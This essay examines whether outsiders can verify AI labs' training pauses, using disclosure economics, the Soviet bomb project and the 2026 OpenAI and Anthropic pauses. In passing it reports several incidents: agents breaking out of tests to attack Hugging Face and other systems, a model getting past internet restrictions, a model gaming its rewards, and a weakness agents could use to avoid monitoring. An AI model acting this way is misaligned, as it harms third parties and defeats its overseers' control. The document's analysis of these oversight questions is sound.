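*Участие в атомном проекте СССР* (Дьяков и Гуревич, 2013), a history from the Leningrad institute where Flerov had worked, dates the disappearance of open papers on uranium to the middle of 1940. A British committee was then studying whether a bomb was feasible, and the American government was funding only a little research. The silence therefore began largely as physicists' caution about a weapon that might be possible, and official secrecy took over later. Anyone who had drawn Flerov's conclusion in the summer of 1940 would have been right that physicists were worried about a bomb but would have overestimated their progress toward one.

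If there was a bomb project, physicists would certainly have stopped publishing. If there wasn't, assume they had an even chance (an invented figure) of stopping anyway, out of caution or because of other war work. The likelihood ratio is then two, so their silence could only double the odds of a bomb project. Flerov was far surer than that, but he also had reasons besides the journals.

Flerov was already arguing for a return to uranium research in December 1941, when the air force let him give a talk in Kazan to scientists evacuated there. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* describes his 1942 letter to Igor Kurchatov, his former superior, as pages of calculations with a sketch of an experimental bomb, and doesn't mention journals. His letter to Stalin pointed to the silence of American, British and German physicists, but it also warned that once the West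 had a bomb, "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the work at home. That warning was about the consequences of being wrong. Someone who believes that a bomb can be built, and that a country without one would be at the mercy of a country with one, has reason to act even if he thinks it only fairly likely that others are building it. The missing papers strengthened a view Flerov already held, and he would probably have asked for much the same thing without them.

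Flerov also counted Germany among the silent countries. In 1945 he went there with a Soviet mission to study the German bomb project, and according to the museum, the Soviet scientists found that it had not advanced very far. His reasoning from silence was therefore fairly accurate for the other two countries but exaggerated Germany's progress.

It is also unclear how much Flerov's reasoning influenced the Soviet government, which had better evidence. Дьяков and Гуревич report that by October 1941 Soviet foreign intelligence had the text of one of two reports by the British committee, with an analysis of the military uses of atomic energy and recommendations for further work. Such a document would hardly exist if Britain had no interest in a bomb, so its likelihood ratio was far higher than that of any gap in the journals. Nobody knows what happened to the originals of Flerov's letters to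 the government, or whether Stalin saw the one addressed to him, though another reached Sergei Kaftanov, the official responsible for science. A government commission decided to recall Flerov from the army in June 1942, and he was back on the institute's staff that August, though Scientific Russia wrongly dates his release to 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western work.

In the decree that followed on 28 September, *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* (1942), the State Committee of Defence told the Academy of Sciences to renew its research on fission and to report by 1 April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. Asking for a feasibility study is a reasonable response to evidence that makes a threat more likely but does not prove it.

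Flerov's method would have failed if applied to Soviet physics. In 1941 two of his colleagues, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, published the first part of a review of fission research. They sent the second part, which correctly estimated the critical mass, to the same journal that year, but it wasn't published until 1983. Meanwhile, the German invasion had almost stopped Soviet nuclear research. An American reader who noticed that the second part had not appeared and reasoned as Flerov did would have inferred a secret Soviet bomb project more than a year before the September decree.

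### When silence is bad news

Western physicists in 1942 did not want Flerov to know what they were doing. A lab that has paused may want its rivals to know, especially if those rivals have promised to pause too. Economists have a theory of how to interpret silence from someone who would gain by speaking.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses a seller of apples to explain what a buyer can infer from silence. Each closed box holds between zero and 100 apples, and the seller knows how many. He may print the exact number on the box, print a vaguer statement such as "at least three apples", or print nothing. He can't lie, because the buyer will count the apples at home and can hold him to what he wrote. If he prints nothing, she can conclude that the box is empty, since he would have done better to say so if it held any apples.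 If he prints "at least six", she can conclude that there are exactly six, since with seven he would have printed "at least seven". The seller foresees this reasoning and prints the true number.

The same logic would apply to pauses if labs could prove them. Imagine five labs that have halted 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of their training, and that all want to appear as restrained as possible. If none of them discloses anything, outsiders can only assume the average, 50%, for each. The labs at 75% and 100% are therefore better off proving their pauses. Once they do, the average among the silent labs falls to 25%, which gives the lab at 50% a reason to disclose. The average then falls to 12.5%, so the lab at 25% discloses too. Only the lab that has halted nothing stays silent, and outsiders can infer from its silence that it has halted nothing. Economists call this unravelling.

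Milgrom proves a general version for a salesman who can conceal facts about his product but can't misstate them. The salesman can always disclose everything, so he will never choose a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the full facts would. A buyer who understands how he chooses his reports will, on average, be correct about quality. If her opinion is correct on average and never too low, it can never be too high either, so the salesman gains nothing by concealing facts. Milgrom describes the buyer as extremely skeptical, because she assumes that whatever the salesman leaves out is as unfavourable as it could be.

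People are less sceptical of silence than the theory predicts. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested the theory in a laboratory under almost ideal conditions. A computer drew a number from 1 to 5 and showed it to one player, who could either report it truthfully or say nothing. A second player then guessed the number and earned more the more accurate the guess was, while the first player earned more the higher it was. The participants played 45 rounds with changing partners and took both roles, so they knew from experience why someone would keep quiet. In theory they should have guessed 1 whenever the other player said nothing. Most guessed higher, many of them far above the average of the withheld numbers, and players with low numbers took advantage of this by saying nothing.

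In the experiment, it also helped to tell the guessers the true number after each round, or how often players had reported each number, but telling them only the average of the reported numbers did not help. People who watch AI labs get hardly any such feedback. They learned how long Anthropic had used Mythos Preview because the company published the dates, and nobody can calculate how often labs disclose their pauses without knowing about the undisclosed ones.

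### When a lab can't prove that it has paused

Unravelling depends on sellers being able to prove what they know. Grossman contrasts the number of oranges in a box, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best in the world, which a patient can't. When sellers can offer neither proof nor a substitute such as a warranty, buyers pay good and bad sellers the same price.

At present, a pause is more like the doctor's claim. A lab that has stopped training can announce it, but a lab working covertly can make the same announcement, and would if it were trying to get rivals to stop. If both are equally likely to make the announcement, it has a likelihood ratio of 1, like the six months of silence in the first example. A paused lab's silence therefore isn't damning either, since the lab may stay quiet because it doesn't expect anyone to believe an announcement.

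Warranties don't solve this by themselves. They work in Grossman's model because the buyer can see when a car breaks down, even if she could never have judged how well the factory built it, and a seller of bad cars can't afford to promise compensation for every breakdown. A lab could promise to pay a large sum if it trained during a pause, but a hidden training run isn't obvious in the way a breakdown is, so someone would have to find it before the lab could be made to pay.

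A pause is also hard to prove because it is a claim about everything a lab is doing. A lab might show visitors a data centre that really is idle while another is busy elsewhere. Milgrom notes that his result takes verification to an extreme, because the buyer must be able to check both each fact and the statement "I have reported everything I know". In a variation of the model, the buyer has time to take in only some of the facts. The salesman then shows her the most favourable ones, and she assumes that everything he left out is no better than the worst thing he showed her. Similarly, if inspectors had time to visit only three of a lab's ten data centres and let the lab choose which, they could protect themselves by assuming that the other seven were at least as busy as the busiest of the three.

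Even this protection works only if the inspectors know there are ten. Milgrom suggests that a model of real concealment might let the number of facts vary in a way the buyer can't verify, but doesn't explore that case. That case matters most for covert work, where the worry is a data centre that isn't on any list, or a training run on a computer the lab has listed as serving customers. Later research on disclosure studied a related problem, in which the buyer doesn't know whether the seller has anything to report.

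### A party with nothing to disclose

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold news, such as an earnings forecast, that would move the share price without changing what the company will earn. One of his two theories is that investors don't know whether the managers have any news, so a manager with a bad forecast can keep quiet and be taken for one who has no forecast.

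This can be calculated for Grossman's apples. Suppose that every quantity from zero to 100 is equally likely, and that half of the time the seller hasn't counted the apples and has no number to print. Buyers can no longer assume that an unlabelled box is empty. Most unlabelled boxes were never counted and hold 50 apples on average, and the rest were counted but held too few for the seller to want to print the number. Buyers end up treating an unlabelled box as holding about 41 apples, so sellers who have counted more than that print the number and those who have counted fewer keep quiet. If the seller has counted nine times out of ten, the figure is 24, and it reaches zero only when buyers are certain that he always counts. Even a small doubt about whether the seller has counted therefore allows many low counts to stay hidden.

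A lab that has paused but can't prove it is like the seller who hasn't counted his goods. It may have kept no records of what its chips were doing, or only records that it could have forged. Iraq was in a similar position after 1991, because it had destroyed banned weapons without keeping the documents that would have convinced inspectors. Outsiders can't distinguish such a lab's silence from that of a lab that is still training.

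Labs also have a reason for silence that Dye set aside. He was concerned with news that doesn't affect a company's future earnings, but news of a pause could well affect them, since customers could move to a competitor that was still improving its models and investors could sell. A rival lab may welcome proof of a pause, but that proof is likely to reach customers and investors too. Jin and colleagues mention another reason from the research on disclosure: a firm that reports good news today will find it harder to explain later why it has nothing to report. A lab that published monthly evidence of a pause would invite suspicion the first time it missed a month, even if the cause was a broken meter.

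An observer should therefore hold a lack of proof against a lab more strongly when more paused labs could and would supply it. In the first example, six months of silence left a pause and covert work equally likely, at 24% each. Suppose the lab also offers no proof of a pause. The two remain equally likely if no paused lab could have offered any. Covert work becomes twice as likely as a pause if half of paused labs would have offered proof, and ten times as likely if nine in ten would have. If methods of proving a pause, such as letting outsiders check how a lab uses its computers, became easier and more common, silent labs that declined to use them would look more suspicious.

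## What outsiders could see of the 2026 training pauses

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI halted parts of its training twice and Anthropic did so once. Both companies later described what they had stopped, so readers can check whether someone who watched only their releases would have noticed the pauses.

### OpenAI's two weeks in July

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It told the public about the pause on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

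OpenAI's announcement gave no start or end date for the pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the company shut down a service used by its training runs on 20 July and later restored it with restrictions. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, also puts the halt in July. In late July, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had already mentioned in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that Sam Altman had said on a podcast that OpenAI had at least partly halted training. If the two-week pause began on 20 July, it ended around 3 August, and OpenAI announced it 29 days after it began and 15 days after it ended.

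OpenAI continued smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products, according to Fortune (2026). It did not mention stopping pretraining. But its largest planned RL run was still on hold on 18 August, with no start date. That delay may have mattered more than the two-week pause, but outsiders were unlikely to notice it because they had not known about the run.

Even the announcement misled some readers about the timing. The technology site TechSpot listed the two-week pause among new measures OpenAI was putting in place, although the pause had probably ended two weeks earlier.

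OpenAI disclosed a second restriction much more quickly. On the night of 6 August, it concluded that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model, and it said so the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. On 18 August, many Astra jobs were still waiting for more secure systems.

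According to OpenAI figures reported by The Next Web, the computing capacity assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the week after 7 August, while capacity assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that total capacity in use dropped by only about 2%. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August. OpenAI had set out to make work on Astra safer, so the shift doesn't mean that the restriction failed. But an outsider who could measure only how busy the company's chips were would have seen almost no change.

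### Anthropic's several weeks in August

Anthropic disclosed its pause on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It paused higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models "for several weeks" in response to its models breaking into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An RL environment is a practice setting, such as a set of programming tasks with a grader. Anthropic also suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly suspended its own.

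The extent of the training pause is unclear. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, wrote that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models, which sounds like all training of those models. Anthropic mentioned only the higher-risk environments, but it added that "the majority of RL has resumed". This could mean that most RL had stopped, or only that most of the paused part was running again. Some high-risk environments were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring. Anthropic did not report stopping pretraining or its staff's use of its models.

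Anthropic had taken a different public position on Friday 14 August. It said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

Anthropic's own pause was almost certainly under way on 14 August. Anthropic gave no start date, but the pause followed incidents that it found in a review prompted by OpenAI's 21 July disclosure and made public on 30 July. Some environments had still not restarted on 31 August, so if the pause began before 14 August, at least those environments were idle that day. A later start would have left Anthropic at most seventeen days to pause for "several weeks" and restart most of its RL.

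The statement, taken literally, is compatible with the pause. According to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, Anthropic told Axios that it had paused some environments to gain time for real-time monitoring and stronger containment. A company can believe that safeguards make a pause unnecessary and still stop the work that lacks them. But few people would have guessed from the statement that Anthropic had stopped anything. On 18 August, Axios described the two labs as publicly diverging and named only OpenAI as pausing work. Its reporters followed both companies closely and had their latest statements, but still missed a pause that was probably at least two weeks old.

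On 31 August, Anthropic also revealed some earlier interruptions. In February it discarded three days of RL on Mythos Preview after the model learned to game its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month while it repaired them, though it did not say that training itself stopped. Product teams also paused most new features that spring. The public learned of the freeze at least four months after it began. Opus 4.7 also came out in April, so customers had no reason to suspect a freeze.

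### OpenAI's halt in September

OpenAI's second pause covered more of its work. On 20 September a model in training got past the company's internet restrictions. According to OpenAI's report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company stopped that run and "subsequently" decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. Much of what staff do with AI agents involves tools, so the halt affected internal deployment as well as training. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* confirms that internal use also had to resume.

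In November, OpenAI said the pause lasted eleven days, from 20 September to 1 October. Condon, however, reported that OpenAI decided to halt development hours after a separate disclosure on Friday 25 September. Both dates can be right if OpenAI stopped one run on or soon after the 20th and the rest on the 25th. In that case, the full halt lasted about six days.

The public heard of the pause on 25 or 26 September, five or six days after it began. This was the only one of the three pauses that a company formally announced while most of the affected work was still stopped. OpenAI was slower to announce the end. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October. Anyone relying on OpenAI's announcements could have believed for those 22 days that the company was still paused, and a rival that had promised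 to stop for as long as OpenAI did might have waited three weeks too long.

OpenAI remained publicly active during the pause. On 28 September it published its proposals for safety documentation during training, and the next day it held DevDay, its annual conference for developers. Most visitors to DevDay would have seen a company busy with its products, even though it had stopped training its best models.

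### The release calendar

OpenAI released a new flagship model roughly every ten weeks in 2026, with or without a pause.

| Model | Release | Days since the previous flagship | Training pause in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | 57 to 86 | None disclosed |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 69 | Two weeks of RL, from about 20 July |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November | About 73 | 20 September to 1 October |

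The pauses can't be seen in the gaps between releases. The two gaps that contain pauses are about equally long, and both fall within the range of possible lengths for the gap that contains none. Counting from general releases would have misled an observer further, because OpenAI would have seemed to speed up in the summer when it paused. GPT-5.6 reached all customers on 9 July, at least 70 days after GPT-5.5, and Astra followed 56 days later.

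Without the pauses, OpenAI might have released Astra and GPT-6.2 a week or two earlier. If each pause delayed the next model by its full length, the gaps between releases would have been about 55 and 62 days without them. The real delay may have been shorter, because staff can use a pause in RL to prepare other work, or longer, if new security rules slowed training after it restarted. Outsiders can't tell without OpenAI's internal schedule.

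OpenAI said publicly on 7 August that it would slow Astra down, and it shipped the model 27 days later. Outsiders still could not measure the slowdown because they didn't know when Astra would otherwise have come out.

A two-week delay can also have many causes. The government's restrictions had held back the general release of GPT-5.6 by thirteen days, almost exactly the length of the July pause. If a model had come out two weeks late, observers couldn't have told from the date whether officials, safety staff or a failed experiment had delayed it.

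Anthropic's release dates show the same problem. It released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, one day after disclosing its pause and 84 days after Fable 5. Fable 5.2 followed about ten weeks later. The first gap was longer, but it includes both the August pause and the nineteen days when the government's order took Fable 5 off the market, so the difference may not be due to the pause.

Specialised releases also continued. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work, on 5 November, according to its *Safety* news page. That was five weeks after training resumed.

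### What outside reviewers checked

Outside researchers worked inside OpenAI that summer, but they were studying how its agents had behaved. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, spent six days at the company. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, writes in a post of the same title that they examined the period from 7 to 13 July, which OpenAI had defined. That period ended a week before the pause began, so records from it could show why OpenAI had reason to stop training, but not whether it did.

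METR had also tested GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI let it send tasks to two versions of the finished model, gave it access to the model's written reasoning, and answered a questionnaire. This kind of access helps METR judge what one model can do, but METR can't use it to tell whether the company is training another.

The terms of that review would also be a problem for checking a pause. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it noted that OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. It warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Nearly all the evidence on whether training has stopped is non-public, so under the same terms a company could suppress a finding that it had broken its own pause.

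In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to avoid monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but Reuters reported that the two organisations had not verified the fixes. Checking a repair to a known system should be easier than confirming that a whole company has stopped a kind of training.

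Anthropic also planned an independent review with METR to study the incidents that led to its pause. Some outsiders must have known directly about one part of that pause, because Anthropic had suspended the cybersecurity tests they were running. They could confirm that those tests had stopped, but they could not observe Anthropic's RL in the same way. None of these reviewers set out to check whether training had stopped.

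### "Pacing the Frontier"

During OpenAI's first pause, employees of the leading labs asked for better ways to slow down together. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported on the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the letter had more than 1,200 signers by the next day. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

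The letter asks the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools for controlling how fast automated AI development advances. The signers argued that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for a coordinated slowdown don't yet exist. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, so people could sign even if they disagreed about whether one was needed yet. According to Mowshowitz, one signer, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, wanted to start with more openness about training and internal deployment.

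Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. OpenAI wrote that AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to pace it. It did not mention in that statement that it had probably paused some of its own RL eight days earlier.

Some people in the industry later credited the letter with the pauses. Nolan quotes Roon, a pseudonymous commentator who signed the letter as an OpenAI employee, asking whether the pauses were a "success story" for it. OpenAI's July pause began before the letter, so the letter cannot have prompted it. Anthropic may have begun its pause after the letter, but the incidents it was investigating were a more direct reason.

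Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, welcomed the pauses as a first step. He told Nolan that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

OpenAI's pauses were partly predictable. Fortune reports that OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, had already committed it to pausing a model's development at the "critical" threshold. But the company itself judged whether Astra had reached that threshold and which work could continue. In September it said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, a condition outsiders could not check.

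The pauses were not verifiable in Adler's sense either, because everything the public knew about what had stopped came from the companies. Anthropic seems to accept the distinction. On 31 August it wrote that a company can slow down on its own, but coordination across the field should be "legible and verifiable".

### Longer pauses

The July and September pauses were short enough for OpenAI to keep to its usual release rhythm. Astra was already in safety testing in early August, so a two-week pause could delay it, but OpenAI would still have a next model to release. A six-month halt to all training would be easier to detect from release dates, because OpenAI would run out of nearly finished models and its ten-week rhythm would probably break. The fact that a two-week pause did not show up in the release dates is therefore weak evidence that a long one wouldn't either.

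Whether outsiders can see a pause depends on how much work a lab stops as well as how long it stops. A lab could pause its largest run for a year and still release a new product every ten weeks from smaller runs. It could also move the chips to other models, as OpenAI did in August. A long pause like this might be no easier to see than the short ones.

The companies' openness about short pauses is also weak evidence that they would be open about long ones. By the time customers heard about the July and August pauses, most of the affected training had resumed. A lab disclosing a pause six months in would have to admit that it had stopped improving its models and couldn't say when it would start again. Whether a company would be willing to admit this depends partly on its motives.

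Other pauses may have happened in 2026. Outsiders know about these three because the companies described them, and they probably wouldn't have noticed if a lab had stopped RL for two weeks and said nothing. More pauses may follow, since OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again and Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

These cases also don't show whether outsiders could catch a lab that lied. If OpenAI had announced the September halt but secretly kept training, the public would have seen the same conference in September and a new flagship in November, perhaps arriving a week or two earlier than it actually did.

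## Whether giving up revenue proves restraint

An AI company that finishes a model and doesn't sell it gives up revenue. A company that cared only about profit would presumably sell the model, so withholding it might seem to show caution. If this inference were reliable, outsiders could judge a lab's motives by the revenue it gave up, even when they couldn't see what it was doing.

### Costly signals

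The argument draws on the theory of costly signals, which scholars of international relations use to explain how rivals can come to believe each other. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* starts from the familiar problem that a person's statements about what she privately knows aren't credible if others know she would gain by misrepresenting it. An action can still persuade them if a liar would lose too much by taking it.

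Suppose a lab could earn $1 billion by selling a new model over the next three months. A cautious lab would give up as much as $1.5 billion to prevent the harm the model might do, while a lab indifferent to harm would give up at most $300 million for good publicity. Only the cautious lab would withhold the model, so outsiders who see a lab do it can infer that it is cautious. If withholding costs only $200 million, both kinds of lab do it and outsiders learn nothing. If it costs $2 billion, neither does. Withholding a model therefore distinguishes the two kinds of lab only when it costs more than an indifferent lab would give up and less than a cautious one would.

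Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They distinguished four kinds of costly signal by when the sender incurs the cost.

| Signal | When the sender pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks a public commitment | Promising to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens later | Building test facilities |
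| Installment costs | Over time, after the commitment begins | Accounting for the use of chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can recover some of the money later | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret |

### The delay of the first Claude

One of the study's corporate examples was Anthropic's first chatbot, Claude, which the company held back until a competitor had released something similarly capable. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner classed the revenue Anthropic might lose as an installment cost. They thought the delay made Anthropic's safety commitments more credible because it showed that the company was willing to avoid the corner-cutting that ChatGPT's release seemed to have caused elsewhere.

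Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a similar account on a podcast in February 2026. According to NDTV, he said that Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and feared that releasing it would start an arms race and leave too little time to build such systems safely. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* reported that he also said Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI by not releasing it. That loss looks enormous now, but hardly anyone in 2022 knew how popular chatbots would become. Anthropic probably expected to lose much less, and that expectation is what matters for judging its motives.

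The study caused trouble at OpenAI because Toner sat on the company's board. Futurism, summarising a New York Times report, wrote that Sam Altman reprimanded her and said the paper put OpenAI at risk during a Federal Trade Commission investigation. He then tried to force her out by turning other board members against her, according to a New Yorker account retold in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023. He returned within days after staff threatened to leave, and Toner resigned. The paper was at most part of the reason for his dismissal. When Toner first spoke at length about the dismissal, in May 2024, she accused him of repeated dishonesty, Fortune (2024) reported.

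Altman evidently thought that praise for a rival's caution could hurt OpenAI. If a reputation for caution is worth that much, even a lab indifferent to safety would give up some revenue to get one.

### How much a delay costs

Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview in 2026 probably cost it less than it first appeared to. The company delayed selling a model of that class for nine weeks after the announcement, until it released Fable 5. Its head of product management, Dianne Na Penn, told Fortune (2026) that it released Fable 5 when it did largely because it had become more confident in its safeguards. Meanwhile, customers who couldn't buy Mythos Preview could still pay for Anthropic's older models. If the company was also short of chips, it could not have sold Mythos Preview to everyone anyway.

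Selected partners could also buy access, but this may have brought in little at first because Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits to the programme. The credits make the sacrifice look larger, but they also let some of the world's biggest companies get used to the model at Anthropic's expense, which is a common way to win customers.

Scarcity may have added to Anthropic's prestige. In April, TPI Media Group carried a report that awe at Anthropic's technology helped the company's business and would make it more attractive if it sold shares, as was then rumoured. Altman called the warnings "fear-based marketing", according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, although he acknowledged that some safety concerns were legitimate. He was criticising a direct competitor, and four months later his own company slowed work on Astra because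 of its possible hacking abilities.

Outsiders can't calculate the net cost of withholding Mythos Preview because they don't know what it would have earned on general release. In the example above, $500 million from partners and $300 million in extra sales of older models would cut that cost from $1 billion to $200 million, and an indifferent lab would then withhold the model as well. Anthropic probably lost money on balance, because nine weeks is a long time to keep a leading product from most customers. This is some evidence, though not strong, that it took the danger of misuse seriously.

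Giving up revenue may also become weaker evidence of restraint over time. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) raises the problem that a signal's meaning can shift as people respond to perverse incentives. If investors and officials admire labs for withholding models, more labs will withhold them to win admiration.

### Not selling and not training

A lab that withholds a product may lose a lot of revenue, but only because it isn't selling the product. It can still train new models and use its best one in its own research, as Anthropic did while Mythos Preview was restricted.

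*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* also evaluates a signal by how hard it would be to send without taking the action it is supposed to indicate. By this test, a delayed product is good evidence of restraint in selling, because customers can confirm that they can't buy it. It is weak evidence of a training pause, because a developer could very easily delay a product and keep training.

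Giving up a lot of revenue can even be a sign that a lab is racing rather than pausing. A lab that turns down $1 billion in sales may want to prevent harm, or it may expect to gain more than $1 billion by keeping the model to itself and getting ahead of its rivals. The more a model speeds up research, the more revenue a racing lab would give up to keep it private. Observers who treat lost revenue as proof of caution could therefore be most reassured when a lab is gaining the largest research advantage.

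Even if a lab gives up revenue because it sincerely fears misuse, that doesn't prove restraint, since the lab may still believe it should train the next model as fast as possible. A rival that has promised to pause if others do needs to know whether the lab is training, and it can't infer that from the lab's motives.

### Suspicions about pauses and warnings

Stopping some training is closer to the restraint that rivals care about, but a lab may also do it out of self-interest. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in the summer of 2026 after their models broke into other organisations' systems. Even a company indifferent to public safety would want to fix that, because an uncontrolled model could damage the company's own computers or get the company sued. The pauses show that both companies were willing to interrupt work to deal with a serious problem. They are weaker evidence of what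 either would do if the danger fell mostly on other people.

Some online commenters suspected that OpenAI had announced its August restrictions as an excuse for disappointing finances. Others replied that the disappointing results were already in the past, and that pausing training wouldn't reduce current sales, which come from released models. The restrictions could still have been an excuse, since investors use current results to predict future ones and might forgive caution more readily than incompetence. But the first group offered no evidence of this, and the break-ins are enough to explain the pause.

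Critics also doubted the companies' talk of slowing down. In June, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option of a pause. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* noted that the company had confidentially filed to sell shares only days earlier. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he didn't think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

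ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* argued that both Anthropic and OpenAI use vague language to please people worried about AI without alarming investors. ControlAI campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence, so almost any company statement would fall short of what it wants. But it was right about the wording, because Anthropic had endorsed having the option to pause without calling for a pause. When CNN asked whether the company wanted the industry to slow down, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said it had built powerful technology and "we're going to keep building it".

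Some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to tone down the warnings, according to a report by The Information cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, while another investor told Axios that the warnings were credible. The objections count against the idea that the warnings are only a sales technique, because investors should welcome good marketing. However, investors can misjudge what sells, and warnings may also help a company recruit staff or influence regulation.

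Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* sets aside the question of motive, because a timeline can't reveal intentions. It notes that Anthropic had a binding commitment when investors valued the company at $183 billion and had dropped that commitment by the time the valuation reached $380 billion. The timing fits a company that abandons promises as they become expensive, but it also fits roughly what Anthropic says happened, which is that more capable models both raised the company's value and made the old promise harder to keep.

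### Anthropic's pledge to pause

From 2023, Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy publicly committed the company not to train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe until it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The pledge was unusually relevant to a pause because it covered training as well as deployment, but it always had an exception. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that the policy's first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover a competitor that was about to reach one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

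Anthropic removed the general pledge on 24 February 2026. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

It still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that case. It will then delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

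The policy contains no promise to delay in a close race against a careless competitor. Both remaining promises depend on evidence about other labs. If a serious rival went dark, Anthropic might not be able to tell how close the rival was to such a model or how good its safeguards were, and then neither promise would apply.

In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* goes slightly further, stating that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. Neither addition obliges Anthropic to pause, but it did pause some reinforcement learning in August.

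Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the February change. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but longer studies hadn't shown that the risk was high. American politics had also turned against regulation. And one company might not be able to achieve some of the safeguards that future models would need, such as protection against the most capable state hackers. In the policy, Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

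Another reason, Williams and Freund report, is that the old pledge discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because it might then have had to pause. This seriously weakened the pledge as a signal, since a company that decides for itself whether the conditions for a pause have been met can avoid the cost of pausing without openly breaking its word.

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, at first disliked the change, then came to think that honesty was better than leaving in place a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, but still thought a real pause would have been a credible sign of serious danger, and that a published report admitting high risk would not get the same reaction. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that many outsiders who followed the matter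 closely believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such commitments by labs worthless.

A public promise constrains a company only if breaking it does the company serious harm. Anthropic lost some trust, but investors don't seem to have punished it, since they valued the company at close to $1 trillion by June. OpenAI did act on a similar promise in August, when it halted Astra work that lacked the controls its framework required. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* questioned whether that restraint would last under commercial pressure.

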